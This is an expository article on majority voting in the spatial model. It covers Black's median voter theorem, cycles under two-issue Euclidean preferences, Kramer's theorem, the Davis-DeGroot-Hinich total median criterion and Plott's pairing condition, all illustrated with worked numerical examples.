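# When majority voting over two issues has a stable outcome: preference restrictions, symmetry conditions and chaos theorems

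## Majority voting over points: the terms and the one-dimensional case

The spatial model of voting represents a group's options as points. Options on one issue, such as the size of a budget, form a line, and options on two issues, such as a tax rate and a level of spending, form a plane. Each voter has an *ideal point*, the option that voter likes best, and prefers options closer to it. The Scottish economist Duncan Black built the model for committees in 1948, and Anthony Downs applied it to competing parties in 1957. According to *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller 2014), both men formalized the old picture of a political left and right, which goes back to the seating of the French National Assembly during the Revolution.

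Suppose a group compares options two at a time and decides each comparison by majority vote. If the options lie on a line, there is essentially always one that survives every such vote. If they lie in a plane, whether one does depends on where the voters stand and on what "closer" means, and often none does.

### Beating, winning and surviving

An option x *beats* an option y if more than half of all voters strictly prefer x to y. A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option. There is at most one, because two Condorcet winners would have to beat each other, and at least one voter would then have to strictly prefer each to the other.

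An *unbeaten point* is an option that no other option beats, which is a weaker condition than being a Condorcet winner. Political scientists also call it a majority-rule equilibrium or a point of the majority core, and Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) call it a "weak Condorcet winner" in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*. Every Condorcet winner is unbeaten, but because of ties, an unbeaten point may not be a Condorcet winner. Suppose three voters at 0, 5 and 10 on a line choose between 3 and 7. The voter at 0 prefers 3, the voter at 10 prefers 7, and the voter at 5 is equally far from both and therefore indifferent. Each option has one supporter, so both are unbeaten and neither is a Condorcet winner.

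The same three voters show why it matters which points can come to a vote. Under *open choice*, any point of the space can, so somebody can propose 5, which beats both 3 and 7 by two votes to one. Under a *fixed ballot*, voters choose from a finite list, and the option that wins can still lose to a point that is not on the list.

Some writers count a majority only among the voters who are not indifferent. If four of seven voters are indifferent and the rest split two to one, the two win by that count but not under the definition used here. Miller considers indifference in a spatial setting rare enough that the two counts give essentially the same results. That is fair for straight-line distance but much less safe for one of the other distances below, under which voters across whole regions of the plane can be indifferent between two options.

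Pairwise majority voting can produce a *cycle*, a chain of options in which each beats the one before and the first beats the last. In Condorcet's example, one voter ranks three options a, b, c; another ranks them b, c, a; and a third ranks them c, a, b. Then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two to one, so whichever option the group chooses, there is another that two of the three voters prefer to it.

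A profile (the full set of voters' rankings) can contain a cycle and still have a Condorcet winner. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, starts with three voters whose rankings of three options produce a cycle, then adds a fourth option that every voter ranks second. The original three options still form a cycle, but the fourth beats each of them, so it is a Condorcet winner even though no voter ranks it first. A different pair of voters supports it in each contest, and no voter belongs to all three pairs. When more than half of the voters rank an option first, the same majority supports it against every rival.

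### Two families of voting rules

A voting rule turns voters' rankings into a choice. It is *majority-consistent* if it elects any option that more than half of the voters rank first, and *Condorcet-consistent* if it elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026), in *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, call majority consistency the majority criterion and prove that it follows from Condorcet consistency. If more than half of the voters rank x first, x beats every other option by majority and is the Condorcet winner, so a Condorcet-consistent rule must elect it.

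A majority-consistent rule need not elect the Condorcet winner. Plurality rule, under which the option with the most first places wins, is majority-consistent. *Condorcet Voting* (Foley and Maskin, 2025) gives an example in which 45% of voters rank the candidates Red, Purple, Blue; 25% rank them Purple, Red, Blue; and 30% rank them Blue, Purple, Red. Purple is the Condorcet winner, since it beats Red with 55% and Blue with 70%, but plurality rule elects Red with 45% of first places.

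When a Condorcet winner exists, it is unique, and every Condorcet-consistent rule elects it. These rules can disagree only on profiles without one. So if a theorem guarantees a Condorcet winner for some kind of electorate, all these rules will give the same result for that electorate.

### Black's median voter theorem

The oldest guarantee of this sort is Black's, which requires preferences to be *single-peaked*. Along an ordered line, each voter has a best option and likes options less the farther they are from it on either side. This determines how a voter ranks two options on the same side of the peak, but not how they compare an option on the left with one on the right. The line can represent a tax rate, a price or, in one of Black's examples, the school-leaving age.

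**Theorem (Black).** If an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences on a line, the median of their ideal points is a Condorcet winner.

Take five voters whose ideal budgets, in millions, are 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90. The median is 30. A proposal of 42, the average of the five, loses to 30 by three to two, because 30 is closer to the ideals of the voters at 10, 20 and 30. The same three voters would also prefer 30 to 31 or 500. A proposal of 25 loses to 30 by three to two as well, because 30 is closer to the ideals of the voters at 30, 60 and 90.

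The same reasoning applies to any odd number of voters n. The median ideal point is number (n+1)/2 in order from the left. Counting the median voter, (n+1)/2 voters have ideal points at or to the left of it, and (n+1)/2 have ideal points at or to the right. Because preferences are single-peaked, everyone in the first group prefers the median to any point on its right, and everyone in the second group prefers it to any point on its left. Each group is a majority, so the median beats every other point.

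The proof uses only the order of the ideal points. If the ideal point of the voter at 90 changes to 900, the average rises sharply but the median stays the same. The voter at 60 also gains nothing by pretending to want 900. Elkind and colleagues explain that a voter who exaggerates away from the median does not move it, and a voter who pretends to be on the other side can only move it further from their own ideal point.

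The argument also holds for a fixed ballot if each voter's favourite on the list replaces their ideal point, provided no voter is indifferent between listed options. For example, if the list is 15, 40 and 70 and the five voters rank options by distance, the voters at 10 and 20 favour 15, the voter at 30 favours 40, and the voters at 60 and 90 favour 70. The median favourite is 40. Only one voter ranks it first, but it beats 15 with the support of the voters at 30, 60 and 90, and it beats 70 with the support of those at 10, 20 and 30.

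With an even number of voters, the guarantee is weaker. If a sixth voter joins at 50, the ideal points are 10, 20, 30, 50, 60 and 90. Every budget from 30 to 50 is now unbeaten, because at least three of the six voters prefer it to any lower budget and at least three prefer it to any higher one. But no budget is a Condorcet winner, since a vote between 30 and 50, for instance, splits three to three. Black left such ties to the chair (Vlek 2009, *Duncan Black*). A Condorcet winner exists only if the two middle voters share an ideal point.

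For an odd number of voters who are never indifferent, single-peakedness guarantees a winner and also makes majority preference *transitive*: if x beats y and y beats z, then x beats z. Majority voting therefore ranks all the options in a consistent order. Elkind and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose three options, called left, middle and right by their places on the line, formed a cycle. One outer option must beat the middle one and lose to the other outer option; say left beats middle and right beats left. Any two majorities share a voter, so some voter prefers right to left and left to middle. That voter likes the middle option least of the three, which single-peaked preferences forbid.

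With an even number of voters there are still no cycles, but ties are not always transitive. Suppose two voters rank the options b, a, c from best to worst and two rank them c, b, a. These preferences are single-peaked along the line a, b, c. The group splits evenly between a and c and between c and b, yet all four voters prefer b to a.

Single-peakedness alone guarantees that the majority ranking has the median voter's favorite at the top, but the rest of the two rankings can differ. Suppose three voters rank four options as a, b, c, d; b, c, d, a; and c, b, a, d. The second is the median voter, and b wins. But the majority prefers a to d, while the median voter prefers d to a, and no voter holds the full majority ranking b, c, a, d. Miller shows that if voters rank options by distance from their ideal points, x beats y exactly when x is closer to the median ideal point, so the majority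 ranking is the median voter's. In the five-voter example, 45 beats 10 because the median ideal point, 30, is 15 away from 45 and 20 away from 10.

### Three voters in a plane

Now let the group decide two issues at once, and let three voters have the ideal points A = (0,0), B = (4,1) and C = (1,4), where each first number is a position on one issue and each second number a position on the other. On a line there was one natural distance. In a plane there are at least three:

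- *Euclidean distance* is the length of the straight line between two points: the square root of the sum of the squared differences on the two issues.
- *City-block distance*, also called Manhattan distance or the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the two differences, the length of a walk along a street grid.
- *Maximum distance*, or the ℓ∞ norm, is the larger of the two differences, so only the worse disappointment counts.

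The choice between them is partly a claim about how people trade one issue against another. Escoffier, Spanjaard and Tydrichová (2022), in *Euclidean preferences in the plane under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms*, report that online tools for matching voters to candidates typically use city-block distance when they cover many issues and Euclidean distance when they cover few.

For the three voters the choice has consequences at once. These are the distances between their ideal points:

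| Pair | Euclidean | City-block | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4.12 | 5 | 4 |
| A and C | 4.12 | 5 | 4 |
| B and C | 4.24 | 6 | 3 |

Suppose the ballot contains only these three points. Under Euclidean or city-block distance, voter C prefers A to B and voter B prefers A to C, so A beats each of the others by two to one and is the Condorcet winner on this ballot. Under maximum distance, voter C prefers B to A and voter B prefers C to A, so A loses to both. Voter A is indifferent between B and C, so both are unbeaten and the ballot has no Condorcet winner. If any point may be proposed, (2,2) beats A under all three distances, because it is closer than A to both B and C.

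The points equally far from two options form a boundary that divides the plane in two. Each voter supports the option on their own side, and the option with more than half of the ideal points on its side wins. Under Euclidean distance, the boundary is the perpendicular bisector, the line that crosses the segment between the options at its midpoint and at a right angle. For A against B, it is the line 8x + 2y = 17. Voter C, at (1,4), is just on A's side, because 8(1) + 2(4) = 16, which is less than 17.

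Under city-block distance, the boundary between A and B runs straight down to (1.5, 1), diagonally to (2.5, 0), then straight down again. C lies to its left, on A's side. Escoffier and colleagues show that the boundary has this form whenever two options differ on both issues by unequal amounts. The straight parts are vertical if the options differ more on the horizontal issue and horizontal if they differ more on the vertical one. Maximum distance gives the same kind of figure turned by 45 degrees. The boundary between A and B then runs vertically from (2,−1) to (2,2), with a diagonal arm at each end. The upper arm passes to the left of C, so C is now on B's side.

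When two options differ by the same amount on both issues, the ideal points equally far from both in city-block distance fill two whole quadrants joined by a segment. For example, every voter whose ideal point is at most 2 on the first issue and at most 1 on the second is equally far from (3,1) and (2,2). Voter A is one of them, B supports (3,1) and C supports (2,2), so neither option beats the other. Under Euclidean or maximum distance, A prefers (2,2), which wins by two to one. Maximum distance also produces wide regions of indifference, but between options that differ on only one issue.

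On a line, the median wins because a rival point can lie in only two directions from it, and in either case a majority prefers the median. In a plane, a rival can lie in any direction. The question is whether there is a point in the plane, for A, B and C or for any other group, that a majority prefers to rivals in every direction.

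## Why single-peaked preferences on each issue do not prevent cycles

Single-peaked preferences on each issue separately are not enough to extend Black's theorem from a line to a plane. Suppose that at any fixed level of spending, every voter has a best tax rate and likes other rates less the farther they are from it, and that the same holds for spending at any fixed tax rate. The group then has a median on each issue, but every point may still lose a majority vote to some other point. This can happen with just three voters who have Euclidean preferences.

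### Single-peakedness with two issues

Single-peakedness on each issue restricts only how voters compare options that differ on only one issue. Euclidean preferences satisfy this condition. If a voter's ideal point is (a,b), the squared distance to an option (x,y) is (x−a)² + (y−b)². With y fixed, the second term is constant, so the voter ranks positions on the first issue by their distance from a. The voter's best position on that issue is a for every value of y, which economists call separability.

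Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti (1993), in *Generalized median voter schemes and committees*, defined a stronger condition, multidimensional single-peakedness, which also covers options that differ on both issues. It uses the rectangle, with sides parallel to the axes, that has the voter's ideal point and an option at opposite corners. The voter must prefer every other option in the rectangle to that option. Euclidean and city-block preferences satisfy this condition because every other option in the rectangle is no farther from the ideal point on either issue and strictly closer on at least one. Preferences based on maximum distance can violate it by producing ties, since a voter at (0,0) is equally far from (2,1) and (2,0).

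Barberà and colleagues used the condition to study rules under which no voter gains by misreporting. When preferences satisfy it, the group can take the median on each issue, and a voter gains nothing by exaggerating. The resulting point is the *coordinate-wise median*. For A = (0,0), B = (4,1) and C = (1,4), the positions on each issue are 0, 1 and 4, so the coordinate-wise median is p = (1,1).

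The proof that the median beats every alternative on a line does not carry over to two issues. On a line, a rival to the right of the median loses because a majority, everyone at or to the left of the median, opposes it. With two issues, if a rival is higher than p on both, the rectangle condition guarantees p the support of only those voters who are at or below p on both. A and C are at or below 1 on the first issue, and A and B are at or below 1 on the second, so only A is sure to support p. Two majorities must share at least one voter but may share only one, so even with 301 voters, p may be guaranteed just one vote, which is not enough to win.

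Euclidean voters choosing from a fixed list of options can violate the condition if each voter's favourite option on the list replaces her ideal point. In an example from Elkind and colleagues, the options are (0,0), (9,1) and (10,10), and a voter's ideal point is (0,9). Her distances to the options are 9, 12.04 and 10.05, so her favourite is (0,0). Since (9,1) lies in the rectangle between (0,0) and (10,10), the condition requires her to prefer it to (10,10), but she ranks it last. On a line, replacing the ideal point with the favourite causes no violations. Elkind and colleagues leave open whether every set of planar Euclidean rankings satisfies the condition for some other choice of axes.

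The condition also restricts little when there are few options and the axes can be chosen freely. Suppose four options are at (1,2), (2,4), (3,1) and (4,3). None of them lies in the rectangle spanned by two others, so every ranking of the four satisfies the condition, including the three in Condorcet's example. No such placement exists for five options, because some option always lies between two others on both axes.

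### A cycle among A, B and C

Take the coordinate-wise median p = (1,1) and two rivals, q = (1.5,1.5) and r = (2,0.4). These are the Euclidean distances:

| Voter | to p = (1,1) | to q = (1.5,1.5) | to r = (2,0.4) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (0,0) | 1.41 | 2.12 | 2.04 | p, r, q |
| B = (4,1) | 3.00 | 2.55 | 2.09 | r, q, p |
| C = (1,4) | 3.00 | 2.55 | 3.74 | q, p, r |

B and C prefer q to p, A and B prefer r to q, and A and C prefer p to r. So q beats p, r beats q, and p beats r, each by two votes to one. These are Condorcet's three rankings, and they arise here even though each voter ranks the points only by their distance from his or her ideal point.

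The rectangle condition determines only three of the nine comparisons in the table: A must prefer p to q, and C must prefer both p and q to r. The distances decide the other six, which the cycle depends on. Under city-block distance, B and C are each 3 away from both p and q, so q no longer beats p and there is no cycle. A coordinate-wise median is always unbeaten under city-block distance, and so is one taken along rotated axes under maximum distance.

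The option r also lies just outside the triangle formed by the three ideal points, and all three voters prefer the point (1.976, 0.494), on the triangle's edge, to r. Majority voting has thus replaced q with an option that the voters could unanimously improve on, and longer sequences of votes can end much farther from the ideal points.

### Kramer's theorem

After Black, theorists looked for weaker conditions that would still rule out cycles. The best known is Amartya Sen's *value restriction* of 1966. It requires that any three options include one that no voter ranks best, one that no voter ranks in the middle, or one that no voter ranks worst. Single-peaked preferences satisfy it, since no voter's worst option is the one between the other two on the line.

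Value restriction rules out cycles because, as in the single-peaked case, any two majorities share a voter. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, the shared voters rank the options a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Each option is then best for one of these voters, middle for another and worst for the third, which value restriction forbids. Sen and Prasanta Pattanaik showed in 1969 that no weaker condition of this type rules out cycles. If a list of permitted rankings includes Condorcet's three, some assignment of those rankings to an odd number of voters produces a cycle.

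Kramer (1973), in *On a Class of Equilibrium Conditions for Majority Rule*, examined how restrictive such conditions are when the options are points in a space with several dimensions. He assumed that each voter's preferences have a utility function that is differentiable and quasi-concave. Differentiable means that the function has no kinks, so it is approximately linear over small enough distances. Quasi-concave means that the points a voter likes at least as much as any given point form a convex region. Euclidean preferences have both properties. Kramer concluded that the equilibrium conditions are incompatible with even a very modest difference in tastes, and that for most purposes they are probably about as restrictive as requiring everyone to agree.

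Cycles are easiest to understand through small moves. At any point in the plane, each voter has a direction of steepest improvement, which for a Euclidean voter points toward the ideal point. The voter favours a small move if it makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with that direction. Suppose that three voters' directions do not fit into any half-plane, as happens at every point strictly inside the triangle of their ideal points. Then for each pair of voters there is a small move that both favour and the third opposes, and the three moves can be chosen to add up to zero.

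For A, B and C, start at the average of their ideal points, (5/3, 5/3):

- A and C favour a move of (−0.08, +0.02).
- From there, A and B favour a move of (+0.02, −0.08).
- From there, B and C favour a move of (+0.06, +0.06), which leads back to the start.

Each stop beats the one before it and the first beats the third, so the three form a cycle, with voters ranking them in the three orders of Condorcet's paradox. Differentiability is needed because the moves are small, and over small distances only direction matters. The theorem does not apply to city-block or maximum distance, which have kinks and so are not differentiable everywhere.

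The cycle does not depend on how much the voters disagree. If every coordinate is divided by a hundred, the three voters want almost the same thing, but all the distances shrink in proportion and the cycle remains. If the three ideal points lie on one line, however, the directions to them from any point fit into a half-plane, and the three Euclidean voters no longer produce the cyclic rankings.

Value restriction and related conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a group that violates them may still have a Condorcet winner. If four voters with the ideal point (1,1) join A, B and C, then four of the seven voters rank p first and p beats every other point in the plane, even though A, B and C still have cyclic rankings of p, q and r. Kramer's theorem rules out one way of guaranteeing a winner from the general shape of preferences, but whether a particular group has a winner depends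 on its members' positions.

### How little the plane restricts rankings

Counting the possible orders gives the same conclusion for fixed ballots. For any three options not on one line, the three perpendicular bisectors between them meet at the point equally far from all three and cut the plane into six sectors, one for each possible order. For p, q and r the meeting point is about (1.61, 0.89), and A, B and C lie in alternate sectors. If the three options lie on one line, the bisectors are parallel and only four orders are possible. City-block and maximum distance also allow all six orders, as Escoffier and colleagues note, so value restriction fails for them too and cannot explain the unbeaten points that exist under those distances.

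With four options, unlike with three, the plane cannot accommodate every ranking at once under Euclidean distance. There are six bisectors, one for each pair of options, and six lines in general position cut the plane into 22 regions. But the bisectors of any three options meet in a single point instead of enclosing a small triangle. Four options contain four such triples, so four regions disappear. At most 18 of the 24 possible rankings can therefore occur together.

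Under city-block distance the maximum is 19, because one pair of the bent boundaries can cross twice and create an extra region. The maximum is also 19 under maximum distance, since turning the plane by 45 degrees converts one distance into the other. Escoffier and colleagues also found that under either of these distances, at most four options can be somebody's last choice, however many options there are. Under Euclidean distance every option can be somebody's last choice, for instance if the options lie on a circle.

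The gap between the number of possible rankings and the number of planar rankings then widens quickly. The table gives the number of planar rankings, from a formula that goes back to Bennett and Hays in 1960, alongside the number of rankings that are single-peaked along a given line, which doubles with each added option.

| Options | All rankings | Planar, Euclidean (at most) | Single-peaked on a line |
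|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 18 | 8 |
| 5 | 120 | 46 | 16 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 351 | 128 |
| 12 | 479,001,600 | 1,992 | 2,048 |

With twelve or more options, single-peaked preferences on a line allow more rankings than preferences on a plane. But the rankings on a line never produce a majority cycle, while those on a plane can produce one among any three options that are not in a straight line. Whether a cycle can arise depends on which rankings occur together, so the number of possible rankings is a poor guide.

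Bogomolnaia and Laslier (2004), in *Euclidean preferences*, proved that any profile of n voters and m options is Euclidean in min(n, m−1) dimensions. With m−1 dimensions, the options can be the corners of a triangle, a tetrahedron or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and every ranking then has its own region of voter positions. With n dimensions, each voter gets an axis. On voter i's axis, the option that voter i ranks k-th has coordinate −k, and voter i is on the positive side of that axis, at distance M from the origin. The squared distance from voter i to that option is M² + 2Mk plus terms that do not depend on M, so when M is large enough, the options that voter i ranks lower are farther away.

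It follows that any preferences over three options can be represented in a plane, and so can any two voters' preferences over any number of options. In *2-Dimensional Euclidean Preferences*, Bulteau and Chen (2022) extended this to three voters with up to seven options. Bogomolnaia and Laslier constructed a counterexample with three voters and eight options. For each of the seven non-empty groups of voters, it has one option that everyone in the group, and no one else, prefers to a central option.

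This profile does not fit in a plane. If we draw a circle centered on each voter and passing through the central option, that voter prefers the options inside the circle to the central one. Three circles through a common point divide the plane into at most seven regions, and one of these lies outside all three circles, which leaves at most six regions for the seven options.

*Real Preferences under Arbitrary Norms* (Zeitlin and Coupette, 2026) proves the bound of min(n, m−1) for every p-norm, including the three distances used here, and shows that any two voters' preferences can be represented in a plane under any norm. For rankings without ties, the smallest number of dimensions that always suffices is still unknown in general.

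### Recognising planar rankings

Efficient algorithms can determine whether a list of rankings could come from positions on a line. For two or more dimensions, Peters (2016), in *Recognising Multidimensional Euclidean Preferences*, proved that the problem is as hard as the *existential theory of the reals*, the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. It is no harder, because the coordinates can be treated as unknowns and each comparison between two options can be written as a polynomial inequality. It is also at least as hard, which makes it NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. For some rankings that do come from positions in a plane, writing down any such positions takes exponentially many digits. Unlike single-peaked preferences, preferences that come from positions in a plane cannot be characterised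 by a finite list of forbidden patterns.

The problem is easier with city-block or maximum distance. Given the order of all the points along each axis and which differences are larger, the absolute values drop out, leaving linear inequalities that a computer can solve quickly. A proposed solution is therefore easy to check, so the problem is in NP. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of such problems, lists whether it is also NP-hard as an open question.

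Despite the worst case, planarity can often be decided for real rankings. Escoffier, Spanjaard and Tydrichová (2023), in *Algorithmic Recognition of 2-Euclidean Preferences*, tested the sets of complete rankings without ties in PrefLib, a public library of preference data. They proved that 91.5% of these sets are not planar and 4.5% are, leaving the rest undecided. Dvořák, Pokorný and colleagues (2025), in *Practical approach to 2-Euclidean Preferences*, reduced the number of undecided sets from 343 to 60. They found that the eight-option pattern above, together with a test based on which voters must be at the edge of the group, is usually enough to show that a set is not planar.

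These figures make the fit look worse than it is, since a single voter can make a set non-planar. When Escoffier and colleagues looked for the best partial fit, they found positions that matched 87.4% of voters in sets with five candidates, but only about 60% in sets with six or seven. So requiring voters to fit in a plane does restrict long lists of rankings, and actual voters often violate that requirement, but it does not prevent cycles.

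### Voting on one issue at a time

If the group never votes on two issues at once, single-peakedness on each issue does guarantee a point at which no majority wants to change either issue while the other stays fixed. Gerald Kramer (1972) and Kenneth Shepsle (1979) independently proposed this idea, and De Donder, Le Breton and Peluso (2010), in *Majority Voting in Multidimensional Policy Spaces*, call such a point a Kramer-Shepsle equilibrium. Shepsle, who was interested in institutions that handle issues separately, proved that these points exist under quite general conditions. The statistician Joseph Kadane analysed the same procedure in 1972 under its parliamentary name, division of the question.

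Voting on one issue at a time is simple for Euclidean voters, because a voter's best position on one issue does not depend on the other. Suppose the status quo for A, B and C is (2.5, 2.5). The median ideal position on the first issue is 1, so A and C vote to move to (1, 2.5). The median on the second issue is also 1, so A and B vote to move to (1, 1). Voting in the reverse order also leads to (1, 1), where every further proposal to change a single issue fails.

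But B and C are worse off, because each was 2.12 away from the status quo and is now 3 away from the outcome. If a motion could change both issues together, they would vote to return to (2.5, 2.5), completing a cycle. The coordinate-wise median is stable only because the rules don't allow such motions.

When preferences are not separable, so that a voter's favourite tax rate depends on how much the group spends, the majority's choice on each issue has to be consistent with its choice on the other. De Donder and colleagues construct an example in which several points meet this condition, but voting on the issues one after the other, with voters looking ahead, cannot reach all of them.

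Even with separable preferences, the outcome depends on how the issues are defined, so whoever defines them can choose between outcomes. Suppose the two numbers are the budgets of two departments. The committee could vote on each budget separately, or it could vote first on the total and then on the difference between the two. The totals that A, B and C want are 0, 5 and 5, with a median of 5. The differences they want, first budget minus second, are 0, 3 and −3, with a median of 0. The result is (2.5, 2.5), with total spending of 5 instead of the 2 that separate votes on each budget would give. The members' preferences are the same in both cases, and they are just as single-peaked on the new issues as on the old ones, because turning the axes by 45 degrees does not change the order of Euclidean distances.

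This also shows that the three voters have no unbeaten point under open choice. An unbeaten point must be at the median on each issue, since otherwise a majority would move it to the median along that issue alone. For division of the question, Kadane concluded that if any point is unbeaten, it is the one that issue-by-issue voting selects. For Euclidean voters the argument works for every choice of axes, so an unbeaten point for A, B and C would have to be both (1,1) and (2.5, 2.5). For any odd number of Euclidean voters, an unbeaten point must be the median in every direction.

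## Euclidean distance: the symmetry that a stable point requires

A point is unbeaten if and only if it is the median in every direction. Otto Davis, Morris DeGroot and Melvin Hinich proved this in 1972 for both even and odd numbers of voters. Their result means that we can test a point by checking the lines through it, rather than comparing it with infinitely many rivals. Groups of voters are almost never symmetric enough to have such a point.

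### The total median

A *median line* is a line with at most half of the ideal points strictly on each side. A *total median* is a point such that every line through it is a median line.

**Theorem (Davis, DeGroot and Hinich).** If voters have Euclidean preferences, a point is unbeaten under open choice exactly when it is a total median.

Suppose first that x is a total median and y is a rival proposal. The voters who prefer y are those on y's side of the perpendicular bisector between the two points. The line through x parallel to the bisector is farther from y, so all of these voters are strictly on y's side of it too. Because this line passes through x, it is a median line, and at most half of the voters are strictly on that side. At most half therefore prefer y, so y does not beat x.

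Now suppose that x is not a total median, so some line through x has more than half of the ideal points strictly on one side. Move from x a small distance ε toward that side, at a right angle to the line, and call the new point y. If a voter on that side has an ideal point at distance s from the line, Pythagoras's theorem gives

(distance to y)² = (distance to x)² − 2εs + ε²,

so the voter prefers y whenever s is greater than ε/2. The number of voters is finite, so one of those on the majority's side is closest to the line. If ε is less than twice that voter's distance, they all prefer y, and y beats x.

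The second half of the proof also shows that if a point loses to some option, it loses to options right next to it. So under open choice, a group cannot protect such a point by ruling out drastic proposals.

The criterion gives a shorter proof that no point is unbeaten when the ideal points are A = (0,0), B = (4,1) and C = (1,4). A line through two of these points leaves only one voter off it, so all three sides of the triangle, when extended, are median lines. With an odd number of voters, each direction has only one median line, the one through the middle voter. A total median would therefore have to lie on all three of these lines, and no point does.

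On a line, majorities can want to leave a given point in only one direction, because more than half of the voters cannot be on its left while more than half are on its right. In the plane, majorities can want to leave in several directions. Miller shows this by drawing a point's *win set*, the set of all options that beat it. In his drawing with five voters, the win set has four petals pointing in different directions, each supported by a different majority of three. A total median is a point whose win set has no petals.

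### How the majority ranks everything else

Davis, DeGroot and Hinich also showed that if each direction has only one median line, as it does when the number of voters is odd, majority preference ranks all options by their distance from the total median m. The majority then has the same preferences as a single Euclidean voter whose ideal point is m.

Suppose y is closer to m than z is, so that m lies on y's side of the bisector between them. The line through m parallel to the bisector is the only median line in that direction. The bisector is therefore not a median line, and more than half of the voters are strictly on one side of it. This must be y's side, because everyone on z's side of the bisector is also strictly on z's side of the line through m, where there are at most half of the voters. So y beats z. If y and z are equally far from m, the bisector passes through m and is a median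 line, so neither beats the other. Jean-Michel Grandmont extended the result in 1978 to a wider class of preferences.

With an even number of voters, a direction can have a strip of median lines. The option closer to the total median may then only tie with the farther one, but it cannot lose. So for any number of voters, if one option beats another, the winner is closer to the total median.

This rules out cycles. Along a chain in which each option beats the one before, the options get steadily closer to the total median, so the first cannot beat the last. If Euclidean voters have an unbeaten point anywhere in the plane, they therefore have no majority cycle. Under more general preferences, a cycle among some options can coexist with a Condorcet winner. For Euclidean voters, a single cycle proves that open choice has no stable outcome, as the cycle among (1,1), (1.5,1.5) and (2,0.4) does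 for A, B and C.

### Plott's pairing condition

In 1967, Charles Plott described what a group with a total median looks like when the number of voters is odd. One voter is at the median, and the others form pairs whose members lie in exactly opposite directions from it.

Take five voters with ideal points at the origin, (2,0), (−1,0), (0,3) and (0,−1). The origin lies on the segment between (2,0) and (−1,0) and on the segment between (0,3) and (0,−1). Any other point is therefore farther than the origin from at least one voter in each pair, and that voter prefers the origin. So does the voter whose ideal point is the origin. The origin gets at least three of the five votes against any other point, which makes it a Condorcet winner.

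The argument does not depend on how far the voters are from the origin. The voter at (0, 3) is three times as far away as the voter opposite. The average of the five positions, (0.2, 0.4), reflects this difference but loses to the origin by three to two. As on a line, moving a voter further out in the same direction does not change the winner, so the origin would still beat every other point if the voter at (0, 3) moved to (0, 300). The rest of the majority ranking also follows the theorem. For instance, (0.5, 0) beats (0, −0.6) by three to two because it is closer to the origin.

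To see why the voters must form pairs, let x be a total median for an odd number of voters n, and suppose that at most one of them has x as an ideal point. Draw a line through x that misses all the other ideal points. If no voter's ideal point were x, one side of the line would hold more than half of the voters, which is impossible because x is a total median. So one voter's ideal point is x, and the line divides the other n − 1 evenly.

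This is true of every such line. As the line turns around x, a voter changes sides when one end passes over them. The division stays even only if the other end passes over another voter at the same moment, and that voter must lie in exactly the opposite direction.

### What a small shift does

Suppose the voter at (2,0) moves to (2,0.5) and everybody else stays put. The option (−0.02, 0.1) now beats the origin by three to two:

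| Voter | Distance to (0,0) | Distance to (−0.02, 0.1) | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0.102 | the origin |
| (2,0.5) | 2.062 | 2.059 | the rival |
| (−1,0) | 1 | 0.985 | the rival |
| (0,3) | 3 | 2.900 | the rival |
| (0,−1) | 1 | 1.100 | the origin |

The ideal points (2,0.5) and (−1,0) no longer lie in exactly opposite directions from the origin, so both voters now prefer some points slightly above the origin to the origin itself. The voter at (0,3) prefers those points too. These three ideal points lie strictly above the line through the origin with slope 0.2, so that line is no longer a median line. No other point is unbeaten either, because with an odd number of voters an unbeaten point must be the coordinate-wise median, which is still (0,0).

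Even a very small shift leaves no unbeaten point. Had the voter moved only to (2,0.01), some option would still beat the origin, but the size of the shift affects how far from the origin such options can be. The options that all three dissatisfied voters prefer to the origin form a thin lens with one tip at the origin. The lens reaches 0.33 from the origin when the voter is at (2,0.5), and less than 0.007 when the voter is at (2,0.01). *On the Size and Location of the Yolk in Spatial Voting Games* uses the yolk, the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line, to measure how far a group is from symmetry. The yolk's radius is zero when all the median lines meet in a total median.

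The example also shows why the condition almost never holds for an odd number of voters. Pairing requires at least three ideal points on one straight line: those of two opposite voters and the one between them. Suppose that voters' ideal points come independently from a distribution that gives every line probability zero. The chance that any three points in a finite group lie on one line is then zero, so an odd-numbered group of three or more voters, however large, has an unbeaten point with probability zero. Stable cases do exist, as the five voters show, but arbitrarily small shifts in the voters' ideal points can remove the stability.

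### Where the pairing is not necessary

The proof above that a stable point requires Plott's condition assumes that the number of voters is odd and that at most one of them is located at the point. Writers often quote the condition as if every stable point required it, without these assumptions. Merrill and Grofman (1997), in *Modeling large electorates with Fourier series*, state the result for an odd number of voters but omit the second assumption. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, keep the second but require only a finite number of voters, not an odd one.

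Adding two voters with the ideal point (1,1) to A, B and C gives a counterexample to both versions. Because (1,1) is inside the triangle, any line through it has at most two of A, B and C on one side, and two is less than half of five. So (1,1) is a total median and, with an odd number of voters, a Condorcet winner. The point (1.5,1.5), which beat (1,1) when only A, B and C voted, now loses to it by three to two. Yet A, B and C cannot be paired in opposite directions from (1,1). McKelvey and colleagues warn of this with a drawing of five voters, two of them at the stable point.

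Two extra voters at (1,1) are enough to stabilise it, because the opposition is divided. An absolute majority there, which would take four extra voters, is not needed.

Now suppose only one voter joins, making four. A line through (1,1) still has at most two voters strictly on either side, which is only half, so the point is unbeaten. Exactly one voter is at that point, as the version of McKelvey and colleagues requires, but the other three, an odd number, cannot pair off. Gokturk, in *Pair-Wise Pareto Optimality, Number Of Voters*, points out that Plott himself dealt only with odd numbers of voters, and adds that many theorists have called his condition sufficient but not necessary. That is right for groups of every kind taken together, but in the case Plott proved, the condition is both necessary and sufficient.

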